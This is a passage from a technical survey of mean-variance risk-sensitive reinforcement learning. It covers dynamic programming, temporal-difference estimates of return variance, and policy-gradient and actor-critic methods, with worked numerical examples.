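The guarantee allows an error in the required mean as well as in the variance, and a small error in the mean can change the variance estimate a lot. If the robot needs a mean of 9.5, the true minimum variance is 50.25. With both tolerances at 0.01, the guarantee allows any estimate from 49.24 to 51.26. Most of this range comes from the tolerance on the mean, because raising the required mean by 0.01 raises the minimum variance by about 1. For whole-number rewards, the estimate is never above the true minimum, so a designer who relies on it may expect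 slightly less variance than any policy can achieve.

A version of dynamic programming also works here if it stores a polygon for each augmented state instead of one number. The polygon contains all the pairs of mean and second moment that the agent can still achieve from that point, and the algorithm combines these polygons backwards from the last step. The polygons may have exponentially many corners, so a practical version has to simplify them as it goes. Mannor and Tsitsiklis expect this to be faster than their interval method, but they report no experiments with either.

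### Alternating between a target and a policy

With the penalized objective, the auxiliary target y gives a simpler way to deal with the squared mean. For any fixed y,

E[(G − y)²] = Var(G) + (E[G] − y)².

The last term is zero when y equals the mean and positive otherwise, so minimizing over y gives the variance. Xia and Yu use this to split the problem into two levels. They search for the best y in the outer level and for the policy that maximizes E[G − β(G − y)²] in the inner level.

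For a fixed y, ordinary dynamic programming can solve the inner problem on a state augmented with a running number. This number starts at y, and the agent subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives. At the end of the run, the agent receives a penalty of β times the square of the remaining number.

The remaining task is to find the right y. Xia and Yu's algorithm starts with any policy and alternates between two steps:

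1. Set y to the mean return of the current policy.
2. Find the best policy for that y by dynamic programming.

Neither step can lower the objective, and the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds, when the policy no longer changes. (If y then lies exactly where the best policy switches from one to another, the algorithm also tries the alternative.)

It can stop at the wrong policy. In Mannor and Tsitsiklis's two-step example, where the agent can gamble and then take or refuse a certain reward of 1, the best policy for each target at β = 4 is as follows:

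| Target y | Best policy for that target | Mean | E[G] − 4 Var(G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.375 | Stop at once | 0 | 0 |
| Between 0.375 and 1.375 | Gamble, take the second reward only after bad luck | 1 | 1 |
| Above 1.375 | Gamble, always take the second reward | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Each policy's mean lies within the range of targets for which that policy is best, so the algorithm stays at whichever of the three policies it reaches first, even though only the middle one is optimal. An agent that starts by always taking the second reward sets y to 1.5, finds that its policy is the best for that target, and stops with an objective of 0.5.

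Xia and Yu prove that the algorithm converges to a local optimum, where switching to another policy with a small probability can't improve the objective. Always taking the second reward is a local optimum. Switching to the optimal policy with probability δ changes the objective from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.5δ + δ², which is lower when δ is between 0 and 0.5.

A designer can avoid bad local optima by trying many values of y. If the values are h apart, one of them lies within h/2 of the optimal policy's mean, and at that value the optimal policy's score is at most βh²/4 below its true objective. The best policy found is therefore within βh²/4 of the optimum. The search takes one run of dynamic programming for each value of y. For whole-number rewards, this gives a pseudopolynomial approximation with a bound on the error in the objective itself. Mannor and Tsitsiklis left open whether a comparable guarantee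 is possible under a variance limit.

### When a local optimum is the best

Xia and Yu also give a condition under which their algorithm always finds the global optimum. States and actions must be real numbers, every average of two allowed state-action pairs must also be allowed, and the reward and next state must be linear in the current state and action, with coefficients that may be random. Averaging two plans then averages their returns in every run. This makes the best score a concave function of y, so any local maximum is also global. The two-step example fails the condition because its actions can't be averaged.

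The multi-period portfolio problem satisfies the linearity condition because next period's wealth is linear in current wealth and in the amounts invested. Xia and Yu's method gives exactly the formula that Li and Ng derived in 2000. Li and Ng embedded the problem in a family of easier ones, which maximize E[aW − βW²] for final wealth W and a constant a. Dynamic programming can solve each of these, and the solution for one value of a also solves the original problem. Expanding G − β(G − y)² gives the same expression with a = 1 + 2βy, apart from a constant. The state doesn't need to include the accumulated reward separately because current wealth already records it.

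Xia and Yu tested the algorithm on an example from Li and Ng's paper with four periods, three risky assets and β = 2. With an initial wealth of 1 and starting targets between 2 and 20, it always converged to a mean final wealth of about 10.1. The numerical runs gave an objective of 5.78, compared with 5.66 from the formula. The example is unrealistic as an investment plan because, under the formula, the investor begins by borrowing about 25 times the initial wealth. A borrowing limit proportional to wealth would rule this out, and the algorithm should still find the global optimum because the set of allowed investments would remain convex.

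The second test was a queue in which a controller chooses how fast to work through a backlog over four periods and incurs costs for both the work and the waiting. The algorithm found the global optimum from every starting point that Xia and Yu tried, but they had chosen the settings to make the problem linear. The backlog starts between 4 and 6 and changes by at most 1 per period, so it can't fall below 0 or exceed the capacity of 10. A queue that might run empty or overflow would not satisfy the condition.

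The third test is more informative because the condition doesn't hold. In it, a shop with room for ten items decides how many to order in each of ten periods under random demand. When the shop started with four items or fewer, the algorithm always found the global optimum. With five or more, some starting targets led to worse local optima, though their objective values were close to the best. Xia and Yu checked the results by searching over y in steps of 0.1. The comparison is reliable because, with β = 2, such a search should come within 0.005 of the true optimum.

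In the shop example, starting from a very high target of 500 always led to the global optimum. This doesn't always work, because a high starting target leads to the wrong policy in the two-step example.

### What hardness means for a designer

Xia and Yu describe their work as the first to solve this long-standing problem in the literature on Markov decision processes. Their algorithm guarantees only a local optimum outside the linear case, and its augmented state can be very large, so it doesn't contradict the hardness results. They also cite a 2025 paper by Xia and Ma on global algorithms, but class it with work on steady-state variance, which is a different criterion from the variance of the total return.

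NP-hardness means that, if P ≠ NP, no algorithm can solve every problem of this kind quickly and exactly, but a particular problem may still be easy. The SUBSET SUM construction is hard only when the rewards have many digits and the answer must be exact. It matters much less to a designer who measures rewards to the nearest cent and can accept a small error, at least if the process has few states. The inventory problem, for example, has only eleven stock levels and whole-number rewards.

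The 3SAT result is more troubling in practice, because rounding the rewards doesn't help. The result applies to agents that choose actions from the current state alone, as ordinary reinforcement learning agents usually do. Adding the accumulated reward to the agent's input therefore makes the pseudopolynomial methods available, as well as allowing better policies.

These methods need a table of augmented states, which is impractical for an agent that works from camera images or hundreds of sensor readings. Ordinary dynamic programming is also impractical for such agents, so their designers already rely on gradient methods that may find only a local optimum. They therefore lose less by adding a variance penalty than the designer of a small process, who could have computed the best policy exactly without it.

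## How can an agent estimate the variance of its return from experience?

An agent that works from camera images or sensor readings has no transition probabilities from which to compute a variance, so it has to estimate the variance from the rewards it collects. The simplest way is to run a fixed policy many times from the same state and take the sample variance of the returns. But the agent then learns nothing until a run ends, and it has to repeat the runs for every state. Temporal-difference learning avoids both problems for the mean return by updating each state's estimate from the estimate for the next state. An agent can learn the variance in the same way, because variance also satisfies recursions that link one state to the next.

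### Two recursions

Write V(s) for the expected return from state s under the policy, M(s) for the second moment E[G²] from that state, and G′ for the return from the next state s′ onwards. After a step with reward r, the return is G = r + γG′, so

G² = r² + 2γrG′ + γ²G′².

Once the agent has reached s′, the average of G′ is V(s′) and the average of G′² is M(s′). Taking expectations therefore gives

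M(s) = E[r² + 2γrV(s′) + γ²M(s′)].

Estimating the expected squared return, M(s), is an ordinary prediction problem with r² + 2γrV(s′) as the reward and γ² as the discount factor. The agent learns M and the expected return, V, together and computes the variance as M(s) − V(s)², which is why researchers call this the indirect method.

The direct method uses the temporal-difference error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), which measures how much better a step turned out than the agent expected. The distance between the return and its mean is then

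G − V(s) = δ + γ(G′ − V(s′)).

Squaring the right-hand side gives δ², γ²(G′ − V(s′))² and a cross term, 2γδ(G′ − V(s′)). The cross term averages to zero because δ is already fixed when the agent reaches s′, and G′ − V(s′) averages to zero from there. With σ²(s) for the variance of the return from s, this leaves

σ²(s) = E[δ² + γ²σ²(s′)].

When V is exact, E[δ²] equals Var(r + γV(s′)), so this is the fixed-policy recursion that follows from the law of total variance. The δ form is convenient because a temporal-difference agent already computes δ at every step to update V(s). The agent then moves its variance estimate σ²(s) a little towards δ² + γ²σ²(s′). On the main road, the delivery robot expects 10 and gets 0 or 20, so δ is −10 or 10 and δ² is always 100.

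### When the value estimate is wrong

Both recursions give the true variance if V is exact, but a learning agent's V never is. Take a state one step from the end of a run, where the return has a mean of 100 and a variance of 25. If M is exact and the agent's value estimate is 101 instead of 100, the two methods give very different answers:

| | Value estimate 100 | Value estimate 101 |
|---|---|---|
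| Indirect, M − V² | 10,025 − 10,000 = 25 | 10,025 − 10,201 = −176 |
| Direct, E[δ²] | 25 | 26 |

The indirect method subtracts 201 too much and produces a negative estimate, although a variance cannot be negative. An agent that penalizes variance would treat this negative estimate as a bonus. In general, an error e in the value V shifts the indirect estimate by −(2Ve + e²) and the direct estimate by e². Adding 1,000 to every return would leave the variance unchanged, but the same error of 1 would then shift the indirect estimate by −2,201.

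The direct method can do worse than this if the value errors at later states go together with good or bad luck. Suppose the first step pays nothing and leads with equal probability to a state that pays exactly 110 or one that pays exactly 90. The variance at the start is 100. If the agent values the two later states at 111 and 89, and the start correctly at 100, then δ is 11 or −11 on the first step and −1 or 1 on the next. The direct estimate is 121 + 1 = 122. The indirect estimate at the start is exactly right, because the first reward is zero and the wrong values drop out of the recursion for M. (At the better of the two later states, though, it is 12,100 − 12,321 = −221.)

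Sherstan, Ashley and colleagues show in *Comparing Direct and Indirect Temporal-Difference Methods* that the error in the direct estimate is at most 3ε if ε is at least as large as both the squared value error and the magnitude of the accumulated average product of δ with the value errors that follow it. Here that product has a magnitude of 11, so the bound is 33. The actual error is 22. The bound applies to agents that keep a separate estimate for each state.

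### Learning the second moment with many states

When there are too many states for a table, an agent can use linear function approximation, which describes each state by a list of numbers, called features, and approximates V and M by weighted sums of them. In their 2013 work on policy evaluation, Tamar and colleagues chose the indirect method for this setting because the equations for V and M are linear, while the equation for the variance contains squares of V.

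Tamar and colleagues consider runs that are certain to end, without discounting. The equation for V doesn't involve M, so the agent can solve it separately. They prove that one round of the two recursions, followed by fitting the results to the features, is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of estimates closer together. The fitted equations therefore have exactly one solution, and they give two algorithms for finding it. Least-squares temporal difference (LSTD) collects complete runs, averages products of features and rewards over them, and solves a set of linear equations for V and then another for M. TD(0) corrects the weights after each run, in steps that gradually shrink. Both algorithms converge to the solution with probability 1.

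The solution may be far from the true V and M. Its error can be up to 1/(1 − c) times that of the best fit the features allow, where c is the contraction factor. For c = 0.95, that is 20 times the error of the best fit. The convergence results also don't show how much data the agent needs. Sangadi and colleagues later derived finite-sample bounds for a related mean-variance method.

More data doesn't always remove negative variance estimates, as Tamar and colleagues show with a chain of 30 states. The agent moves forward with probability 0.7 and back with probability 0.3, and each step costs 1 until it reaches the end. They approximated V by a straight line and M by a quadratic, and solved the fitted equations exactly, so there was no sampling noise. The estimated variance was still negative in the last two states. The true variance in the last state is only about 13, while the second moment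 at the start of the chain is above 5,000, so a curve that fits the whole chain well can easily be off by more than 13 at the end.

They fix this by requiring M ≥ V² at a chosen set of states while fitting M, which gave positive variances throughout the chain. However, the constraint guarantees only that the estimated variance is nonnegative, and only at the chosen states.

Tamar and colleagues also tested LSTD on a pinball maze, in which a controller pushes a ball past sharp-edged obstacles to a target. The state is the ball's position and velocity, random noise disturbs the velocity, and each step carries a penalty of 1. They divided the maze into 2,500 tiles and estimated the standard deviation of the return in each tile, using 3,000 runs in total. For comparison, they computed the sample standard deviation at 2,500 points with 500 runs from each, or 1,250,000 runs in total. The two maps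 look similar, though they report no numerical error. LSTD needed fewer runs partly because it used each run for every tile the ball crossed. Sample variances could reuse runs in the same way, so the 400-fold difference probably overstates the advantage of temporal-difference learning.

The expected return falls roughly in proportion to the distance from the target, but the map shows that the standard deviation does not rise in the same way. It is higher in an area before the first turn than at the farthest point of the maze. *Learning the Variance of the Reward-to-Go* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2016), a longer version of this work, applied the method to option pricing and again reported needing far fewer samples than standard simulation.

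### Direct and indirect estimates compared

Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, extended the direct method to the λ-return, a training target that mixes observed rewards with the agent's own estimates:

L = r + γ[(1 − λ)V(s′) + λL′],

where L′ is the λ-return from the next state. At λ = 0 the target is r + γV(s′), and at λ = 1 it is the full return. When V is exact, the variance of L obeys the direct recursion with γ²λ² in place of γ².

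A designer who wants to penalize Var(G) needs λ = 1, because lower values leave out part of the variance. For example, over four undiscounted steps with independent rewards of variance 1, the return has a variance of 4, but the λ-return with λ = 0.9 has a variance of only about 3. The variance of the λ-return is still useful for measuring the noise in the agent's training targets. White and White used it in 2016 to adjust λ automatically during learning, and Sherstan and colleagues compare their own method with White and White's indirect method.

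Most of the comparison uses two small problems with a separate estimate for each state. One is a four-step chain in which every reward has mean 1 and variance 1, and the other is a random process with a different discount factor and λ in each state. The team typically averaged results over 30 repetitions and obtained the true variances by simulation.

With equal step sizes for all estimates, the two methods performed about equally well on the chain. When V learned ten times faster than M, the indirect estimate fell well below zero before recovering, because V² grew faster than M. The direct estimate rose smoothly to the right value. When V learned ten times more slowly than M, both methods overshot, the indirect one by more. With V fixed at its true value, the indirect estimates also fluctuated more than the direct ones.

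The update formulas explain this. Let α be the step size for V and α′ the step size for M or for the direct variance estimate. Sherstan and colleagues work out how much a single step changes the indirect estimate, assuming that the agent moves to a new state. Apart from a small term in α², the change is the direct method's update plus

2(α′ − α)δV(s).

If V(s) is 100, δ is 5, α is 0.01 and α′ is 0.001, this extra term is −9, while δ² adds only 0.025 to the direct estimate. A step with δ = −5 would contribute +9. These contributions cancel on average once V is accurate, but they make the indirect estimate very noisy. The term disappears if the step sizes are equal, but methods that tune step sizes automatically will usually choose different ones. When the team used one such method, the indirect estimates were again noisier.

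The result was more mixed when Sherstan and colleagues deliberately added fixed random errors to V. The indirect estimates were closer to the truth on average, and the direct ones tended to be too high. But the indirect estimates fluctuated so much more that their mean squared error was larger. The indirect method might therefore be better here for an agent that could average its variance estimates over a long period.

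Sherstan and colleagues ran one test with linear function approximation, on the 30-state chain that had produced negative variances. They used the step size that worked best for the indirect method for both methods, and the direct method still did far better over 100 runs. This is encouraging, but it is a single small problem that the theory behind the direct method doesn't cover.

### Using the spread of the value estimates instead

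Either recursion requires a second critic, a learned part of the agent that predicts the variance or second moment, in addition to the critic that predicts the mean. Panda and colleagues object that the second critic adds a step size to tune and another source of error. Their random scaling and bootstrap methods replace it with a statistic computed from the value estimates.

For random scaling, let Q₁, …, Qₙ be the successive estimates of the expected return for one state and action, and let Q̄ be their average. With Sⱼ for the sum of the first j deviations from Q̄, the statistic is

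(S₁² + S₂² + … + Sₙ²)/n².

The agent can update the variance estimate from three running quantities without storing the history. The bootstrap statistic is the sample variance across ten copies of the estimates. Capping both statistics keeps large early values from overwhelming the reward.

Their grid experiment has a central zone where rewards are random but have the same average as elsewhere, so only an agent penalized for variance benefits from going around it. With random scaling and β = 0.1, the variance of the return fell from about 3,000 to about 500, while the mean stayed at roughly 35 to 40. In a separate comparison on the grid, both statistics reduced variance at least as much as Jain and colleagues' actor-critic method, which uses a learned variance critic. In a continuous version of the task, variance was 40–50% lower than with no penalty.

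The grid is a favorable test for these statistics because the random rewards that make returns vary also keep the value estimates moving. The wire-manufacturing study is less artificial, but it includes no learned variance critic, so it can't show whether the replacement is as good. In that study, random scaling made returns less variable and raised the average of the worst tenth from 50.77 to 52.55.

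Random scaling's 63% reduction in the standard deviation of the return, from 6.78 to 2.52, depends heavily on the baseline. The bootstrap, at its best setting of β = 0.1, reached the same 2.52 from a baseline of 4.48, a 44% reduction. Both baselines use β = 0, which removes the penalty, so the choice of statistic should make no difference. The gap between 6.78 and 4.48 therefore appears to be chance variation between training runs, even though each figure averages ten of them. Measured against the lower baseline, random scaling's reduction would also be 44%. The result was also sensitive to the control settings, and the best reduction was 13% when the team scaled the heater adjustments by 2.0 instead of 1.5.

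Because both statistics measure noise in the value estimates, the penalty can also diverge from the variance of the return. Panda and colleagues' convergence proof requires step sizes that shrink towards zero. Under that condition, all ten bootstrap copies converge to the same numbers, so the penalty goes to zero. The robot would then ignore risk on a road that still yields 0 or 20. With a fixed step size, the copies always differ somewhat, by an amount that depends on the step size. Halving a small step size roughly halves the penalty.

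Random scaling doesn't fade in this way, because its formula multiplies by the amount of data, which offsets the shrinking noise in an average. But it can make an action that the agent rarely tries look much riskier than an equally variable one that it tries often, unless the cap applies. For an action that ends the run with a return of variance σ², the statistic settles at an average of about σ²/(6p), where p is the fraction of all steps on which the agent updates the estimate for that action. For the main road, this is about 17 if the agent updates the estimate on every step and about 170 if it does so on every tenth.

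Changes in the estimate from ordinary learning also raise the statistic. The footbridge always returns 9, but a robot that starts with an estimate of 0 and moves halfway to 9 after each trip has estimates of 4.5, 6.75, 7.875 and 8.4375 after its first four trips. Random scaling computes 0.91 from these estimates, although the variance of the return is zero. This error shrinks as the robot makes more trips.

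### Borrowed data, shared features and rare states

Learning becomes harder when the data come from a different policy than the one the agent wants to evaluate. The agent can correct for this with importance sampling, which weights data by the probability of the action under the policy being evaluated, divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. Suppose the robot wants to evaluate always taking the footbridge, which always gives a return of 9, using data from a policy that takes it 10% of the time. The weight is 10 for footbridge trips and 0 for the rest, so the weighted return is 90 in a tenth of the runs and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 9, which is correct, but its variance is 729, while the true variance is 0.

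Sherstan and colleagues therefore distinguish the variance of the return under the policy of interest from the variance of the weighted return. A risk penalty requires the first, which the agent can estimate by weighting its updates to the variance estimate instead of weighting the returns. In their small test, the direct and indirect methods estimated this variance about equally well. Large weights still make the updates noisy. Panda and colleagues cap the weights in their proof for this setting, which limits the noise but can bias the estimates. They also have to assume that the value estimates remain stable, which isn't guaranteed even if the data include every relevant action.

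With function approximation, a variance estimate can include differences between states as well as randomness in the return. Suppose the return is always 90 from one state and always 110 from another, the two states are equally common, and the agent's features are identical for both. The agent will value both states at 100, and the direct and indirect methods will both give a variance of 100, even though each state's return is certain. A penalty on this variance would push the agent away from both states, whereas with features that distinguish them, the estimated variance of each could fall to zero.

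Rarely visited states are a problem for every method here. Tamar and colleagues assume that the policy visits every state with positive probability, but their fit weights errors by the number of visits, so a rarely visited state has little influence on the fit. Estimating variance takes a lot of data even with a separate estimate for each state. If returns are roughly normal, the sample variance of ten independent returns has a standard error of 47% of the true variance, and reducing this to 5% takes about 800 returns. It takes more data if returns are occasionally extreme, and the estimate leaves out any rare disaster that never occurs in the data.

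## How do policy-gradient and actor-critic methods optimize mean and variance?

Finding the best mean-variance policy is NP-hard, so most learning methods improve the policy locally. They repeatedly adjust its parameters θ a little in the direction that raises E[G] − β Var(G). The main difficulty is estimating that direction from sampled runs.

### The gradient

With ψ for ∇log P(run), the ordinary policy gradient is ∇E[G] = E[Gψ]. The agent computes ψ by adding up ∇log π(a|s) over the steps of the run, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. The same formula works for the squared return and gives ∇E[G²] = E[G²ψ]. Since Var(G) = E[G²] − E[G]², the gradient of the penalized objective is

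∇E[G] − β(∇E[G²] − 2E[G]∇E[G]).

Suppose the delivery robot has one parameter θ and takes the road with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Then ψ is 1 − p after a trip by road and −p after a trip by footbridge. At p = 1/2, the gradient of the mean is 0.25. The gradient of the second moment is 29.75, and 2E[G]∇E[G] is 2 × 9.5 × 0.25 = 4.75, so the gradient of the variance is 29.75 − 4.75 = 25. With β = 0.02, the gradient of the penalized objective is 0.25 − 0.02 × 25 = −0.25, so the update lowers θ and the robot takes the footbridge more often.

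### Why the product needs two batches

A single run gives unbiased estimates of ∇E[G] and ∇E[G²], but not of the product E[G]∇E[G], because multiplying G by Gψ from the same run gives G²ψ. For the robot, G²ψ averages 29.75, while the true product is 2.375. The estimated variance gradient then averages 29.75 − 2 × 29.75 = −29.75, which has the wrong sign, so using it to reduce the robot's variance would increase the variance instead.

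A larger batch reduces the bias without removing it, because the product of two batch averages still includes each run multiplied by itself. The bias in the product is 27.375/n for a batch of n runs:

| Runs in the batch | Average estimate of ∇Var(G) (true value 25) |
|---|---|
| 1 | −29.75 |
| 2 | −2.4 |
| 10 | 19.5 |
| 100 | 24.5 |

Double sampling removes the bias by estimating E[G] from one batch and ∇E[G] from another. Because the batches are independent, the expected product of the two estimates equals the product of their expectations. *An Alternative to Variance* splits each batch in half to do this. It also rejects a claim that double sampling requires a simulator that can draw two next states from the same state, since separate complete runs are enough. The agent can also avoid splitting the batch by multiplying each run's Gψ by the average return of the other n − 1 runs, which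 is still unbiased and uses all the data.

### Why squared returns make updates noisy

Even with the exact value of E[G], the robot's estimate of the variance gradient can be very noisy. At p = 1/2, the estimate from one run, G²ψ − 2E[G]Gψ, has a standard deviation of about 20. Reducing the standard error to 5 takes 17 runs. If every delivery earned an extra 100 on either route, the variance and its gradient would stay the same, but the standard deviation of the estimate would rise to about 5,970, and the same precision would take 1.4 million runs.

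Much of this noise is avoidable. The average of ψ is zero, so adding a constant multiple of ψ to an estimate doesn't bias it. Adding E[G]²ψ turns the estimate into (G − E[G])²ψ, which depends only on how far the return is from its mean:

| Estimate from one run | Standard deviation, original rewards | Standard deviation, 100 added to each return |
|---|---|---|
| G²ψ − 2E[G]Gψ | 20 | 5,970 |
| (G − E[G])²ψ | 25 | 25 |

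This correction removes the effect of a constant, but it doesn't help when the returns are far apart, as they often are early in training, when some runs succeed and others fail.

### Tracking the mean on a faster timescale

In 2012, Tamar and colleagues avoided double sampling by keeping running estimates of the mean and variance. Their algorithm maximizes

E[G] − κ max(0, Var(G) − v)²,

where v is the variance limit and κ sets how heavily the objective penalizes exceeding it. After each run the agent makes three updates:

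1. μ̂ ← μ̂ + a(G − μ̂)
2. σ̂² ← σ̂² + a(G² − μ̂² − σ̂²)
3. θ ← θ + b[G − β̂(G² − 2μ̂G)]ψ, where β̂ = 2κ max(0, σ̂² − v)

All three use the estimates from before the run. (The published third update has 2μ̂ in place of 2μ̂G, which appears to be a misprint, since the paper's own gradient formula includes the return.)

The step size b for the policy must shrink faster than a, so that b/a tends to zero. For example, if a = 1/k^0.6 and b = 1/k after k runs, b is 2.5% of a after 10,000 runs. The policy then changes so slowly that μ̂, an average over many earlier runs, stays close to the current policy's mean, and those earlier runs replace the second batch.

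Tamar and colleagues prove that the gradient of the objective converges to zero with probability 1, so the policy settles at a local optimum. They assume that the mean and variance are smooth functions of θ and that the run's end state is reachable under every policy. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. It also applies to a fixed κ, and with a finite κ the variance usually ends up slightly above the limit. Tamar and colleagues therefore suggest solving the problem with successively larger values of κ, starting each time from the previous solution.

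With a variance limit of 50, this penalty makes the robot randomize between the two routes, which no constant β can do. Mixing is best because the weight β̂ rises as the robot takes the road more often and falls to zero once the variance is within the limit. At κ = 0.001, the robot takes the road 55% of the time, with a variance of 55. At κ = 0.01, it takes the road just over half the time, with a variance of 50.5.

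Tamar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated portfolio. At each step the investor could put a fixed fraction of the cash into an asset that had a varying interest rate, locked the money up for several periods, and might default. The rest stayed in a safe asset that the investor could sell at any time. Limiting the variance to 20 gave a lower return and less risk than maximizing the mean alone. The updates worked on this small problem, but the only baseline was the policy that ignored risk.

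The team also maximized the Sharpe ratio, and the resulting policy almost never bought the risky asset. The gradient suggests why. Apart from a positive factor, the gradient of E[G]/√Var(G) is

∇E[G] − (E[G]/(2 Var(G))) ∇Var(G),

which amounts to a variance penalty with β = E[G]/(2 Var(G)). For the robot at p = 1/2, this weight is about 0.095, more than nine times the break-even value of 0.01. As the robot moves to the footbridge, the variance falls and the weight grows further, so caution reinforces itself.

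### Treating the mean as a variable

Xie and colleagues (2018), in *A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization*, use an auxiliary target y in place of the unknown mean. The agent maximizes E[G − β(G − y)²] over both θ and y. The product of two expectations has disappeared, so a single run gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient for each variable. In this notation, the updates are

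1. y ← y + a(G − y)
2. θ ← θ + b[G − β(G − y)²]ψ

(The published objective uses a different but equivalent form, in which y is larger by 1/(2β).)

These updates are almost the same as those of Tamar and colleagues with a constant β. Expanding the square in the second update gives G − β(G² − 2yG) − βy². The last term only adds a multiple of ψ, which averages to zero, and it is also the correction that removes the noise from a constant reward.

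In the two-timescale method, an outdated mean estimate μ̂ makes the policy update point in the wrong direction, so the estimate has to keep up with the policy. With an auxiliary target y, an outdated value still gives the correct gradient of the joint objective at the current θ and y, so neither step size has to shrink faster than the other. When no small change to θ or y can improve the joint objective, y equals the mean return and the gradient of the original objective is zero.

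The new form doesn't remove bad local optima. The updates are a sampled version of Xia and Yu's later alternating algorithm, which can stop at a suboptimal policy even when the model is known.

*An Alternative to Variance* compares double sampling with the methods of Tamar et al. and Xie et al. in a maze. The shorter path to the goal crosses a state whose reward is −15, −1 or 13, with a mean of −1. A longer path avoids this state and has no randomness. Every other move has a reward of −1, and a run ends after at most 100 steps. Double sampling performed well with 50 runs per update when the goal reward was 20. When the goal reward was 40, all three methods did worse on average over ten repetitions, even though raising this fixed reward doesn't change the variance of either path's total reward.

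The paper attributes this to the squared return, which makes the gradient estimates sensitive to scale. The objective may also contribute. With a goal reward of 20, the safe path returns 10, while a run that never reaches the goal returns about −100, a gap of 110. If the agent reaches the goal with a small probability q, the mean rises by about 110q and the variance by about 110²q. For β above 1/110, reaching the goal more often lowers the objective at first, so the agent may learn to fail every time. Raising the goal reward to 40 widens the gap to 130 and lowers this threshold to 1/130.

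The same three methods also failed in a simulated moon landing, where a successful landing earns a reward of 100. Xie and colleagues' method learned to land partway through training but soon lost the ability. The comparison was meant to support a different measure of spread, so the tests deliberately used rewards likely to cause trouble. The results still show that a method with a convergence proof can fail on a simple task.

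### Why discounting complicates an actor-critic

The methods so far use the return of a complete run. An actor-critic method uses a critic's predictions instead, so the policy (the actor) can learn during a run. For the mean, this is straightforward, because

∇E[G] = E[Σₜ γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)],

where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s.

The second moment is harder to handle because its recursion, M(s) = E[r² + 2γrV(s′) + γ²M(s′)], also contains V. Changing the policy changes both V and M, so the gradient of M includes the term 2γr∇V(s′). The recursion for M discounts later states by γ², while ∇V(s′) is itself a sum over later states discounted by γ. To compute this gradient directly, the agent would need ∇V at every state it might reach.

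Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh, in papers of 2013 and 2016, considered that impractical and estimated the gradient by perturbing the policy's parameters. One of their methods is simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). The agent draws a vector Δ whose entries are each 1 or −1 at random and evaluates the policy at θ and at θ + hΔ, where h is a small number. The estimated gradient for parameter i is

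[f(θ + hΔ) − f(θ)]/(hΔᵢ),

where f is the critic's estimate of the mean or second moment from the starting state. The agent combines the two gradients as in the formula for the penalized objective.

SPSA needs only two policy evaluations, however many parameters there are. But it changes every parameter at once, so each component of the estimate includes random contributions from all the others. With 1,000 equally influential parameters, the standard deviation of this noise is about 32 times the component being estimated. A large h makes the estimate less accurate where f is curved, while a small h magnifies errors in the critic, because the formula divides them by h. Prashanth and Fu also point out that perturbation treats the decision process as a black box and ignores its Markov structure.

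Perturbation isn't the only way around the problem. If the agent records C, the discounted reward it has accumulated before step t, the return is C plus γᵗ times the return from that step onwards. Squaring this sum gives a policy gradient in which the weight on ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) is

γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ)[1 + 2β(E[G] − C)] − βγ²ᵗ M(sₜ, aₜ),

where M(s, a) is the second moment of the return after taking action a in state s. The awkward term has become a product of the accumulated reward and the ordinary value, both of which are available during the run. E[G] can come from a running average.

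In the two-step gambling example with β = 4, the best policy has a mean return of 1. After a loss, C is 0, and the weight for taking the second reward is 1 × (1 + 8) − 4 = 5. After a win, C is 1, and the weight is 1 − 4 = −3. Refusing has a weight of 0 in both cases, so the agent should take the reward only after losing, as the optimal plan requires. A policy that doesn't use C as an input has to act on an average of the two weights.

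### How much data does perturbation require?

Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh proved that their method converges eventually but did not say how fast. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of an Actor-Critic Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization* (Sangadi, Prashanth L.A. and Jagannathan, 2024) derives convergence rates for a modified version. The critic approximates the mean and second moment by weighted sums of features and updates the weights by temporal-difference learning.

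With a constant step size, the effect of the initial weights shrinks exponentially, but some error from sampling noise remains. Averaging the weights over the later part of training removes this error in the long run. The mean squared distance between the averaged weights and the solution of the fitted equations then falls in proportion to 1/t after t updates. Sangadi and colleagues also prove a version of this result that holds with high probability.

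The step size must stay below a limit that depends on μ, the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of a matrix built from the features, transition probabilities and rewards. A designer usually can't compute μ, so Sangadi and colleagues add a regularized version that pulls the weights slightly towards zero at each update. This allows a step size that doesn't depend on μ, although the error bound still depends on μ.

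The bounds are also useful only if μ is positive, and rewards of ordinary size can make it negative. For example, in a process with one state, a constant feature of 1, a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, μ is about −0.76, so no positive step size meets the condition. The updates still converge if the step size is small enough, but the theorem doesn't cover this case. Rescaling the reward to 0.1 per step raises μ to about 0.04.

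For the actor, Sangadi and colleagues prove that after n iterations

E[‖∇L(θ)‖²] ≤ C₀/n^(1/4),

where L is the negative of the penalized objective, apart from a constant, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the problem. The bound applies to a policy drawn at random from those produced during training, and it holds for a fixed β. It therefore doesn't show that the agent will meet a variance limit.

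The rate is slow. For n = 10,000 actor iterations, the theorem sets the actor's step size to 0.001 and the perturbation h to 0.1. In each iteration the critic processes 10,000 transitions for each of two policies, for a total of 200 million. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many iterations, and because each iteration also uses 16 times as much data, it takes 256 times as many transitions. Bringing the bound down to ε therefore takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ actor iterations and ε⁻⁸ transitions. Sangadi and colleagues give ε⁻⁴ as the total number of samples, but that leaves out the critic's samples within each iteration.

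These are upper bounds, so an agent may learn much faster in practice. They rely on the simplifying assumptions that the critic's features represent the mean and second moment from the starting state exactly for every policy, and that the transitions are independent draws from the policy's long-run distribution. Consecutive transitions in a real run are correlated, but Sangadi and colleagues say that known techniques extend the critic's bounds to that case.

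A small gradient also doesn't guarantee a good policy. Suppose β = 0.02 and the robot takes the road 99.9% of the time. Its objective is about 8, compared with 9 for the footbridge. The gradient is only about −0.001, because the policy is so close to deterministic that a small change in θ hardly changes the robot's behavior. The squared gradient is about one millionth, which would satisfy a strict convergence test.

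### Learning the variance with its own critic

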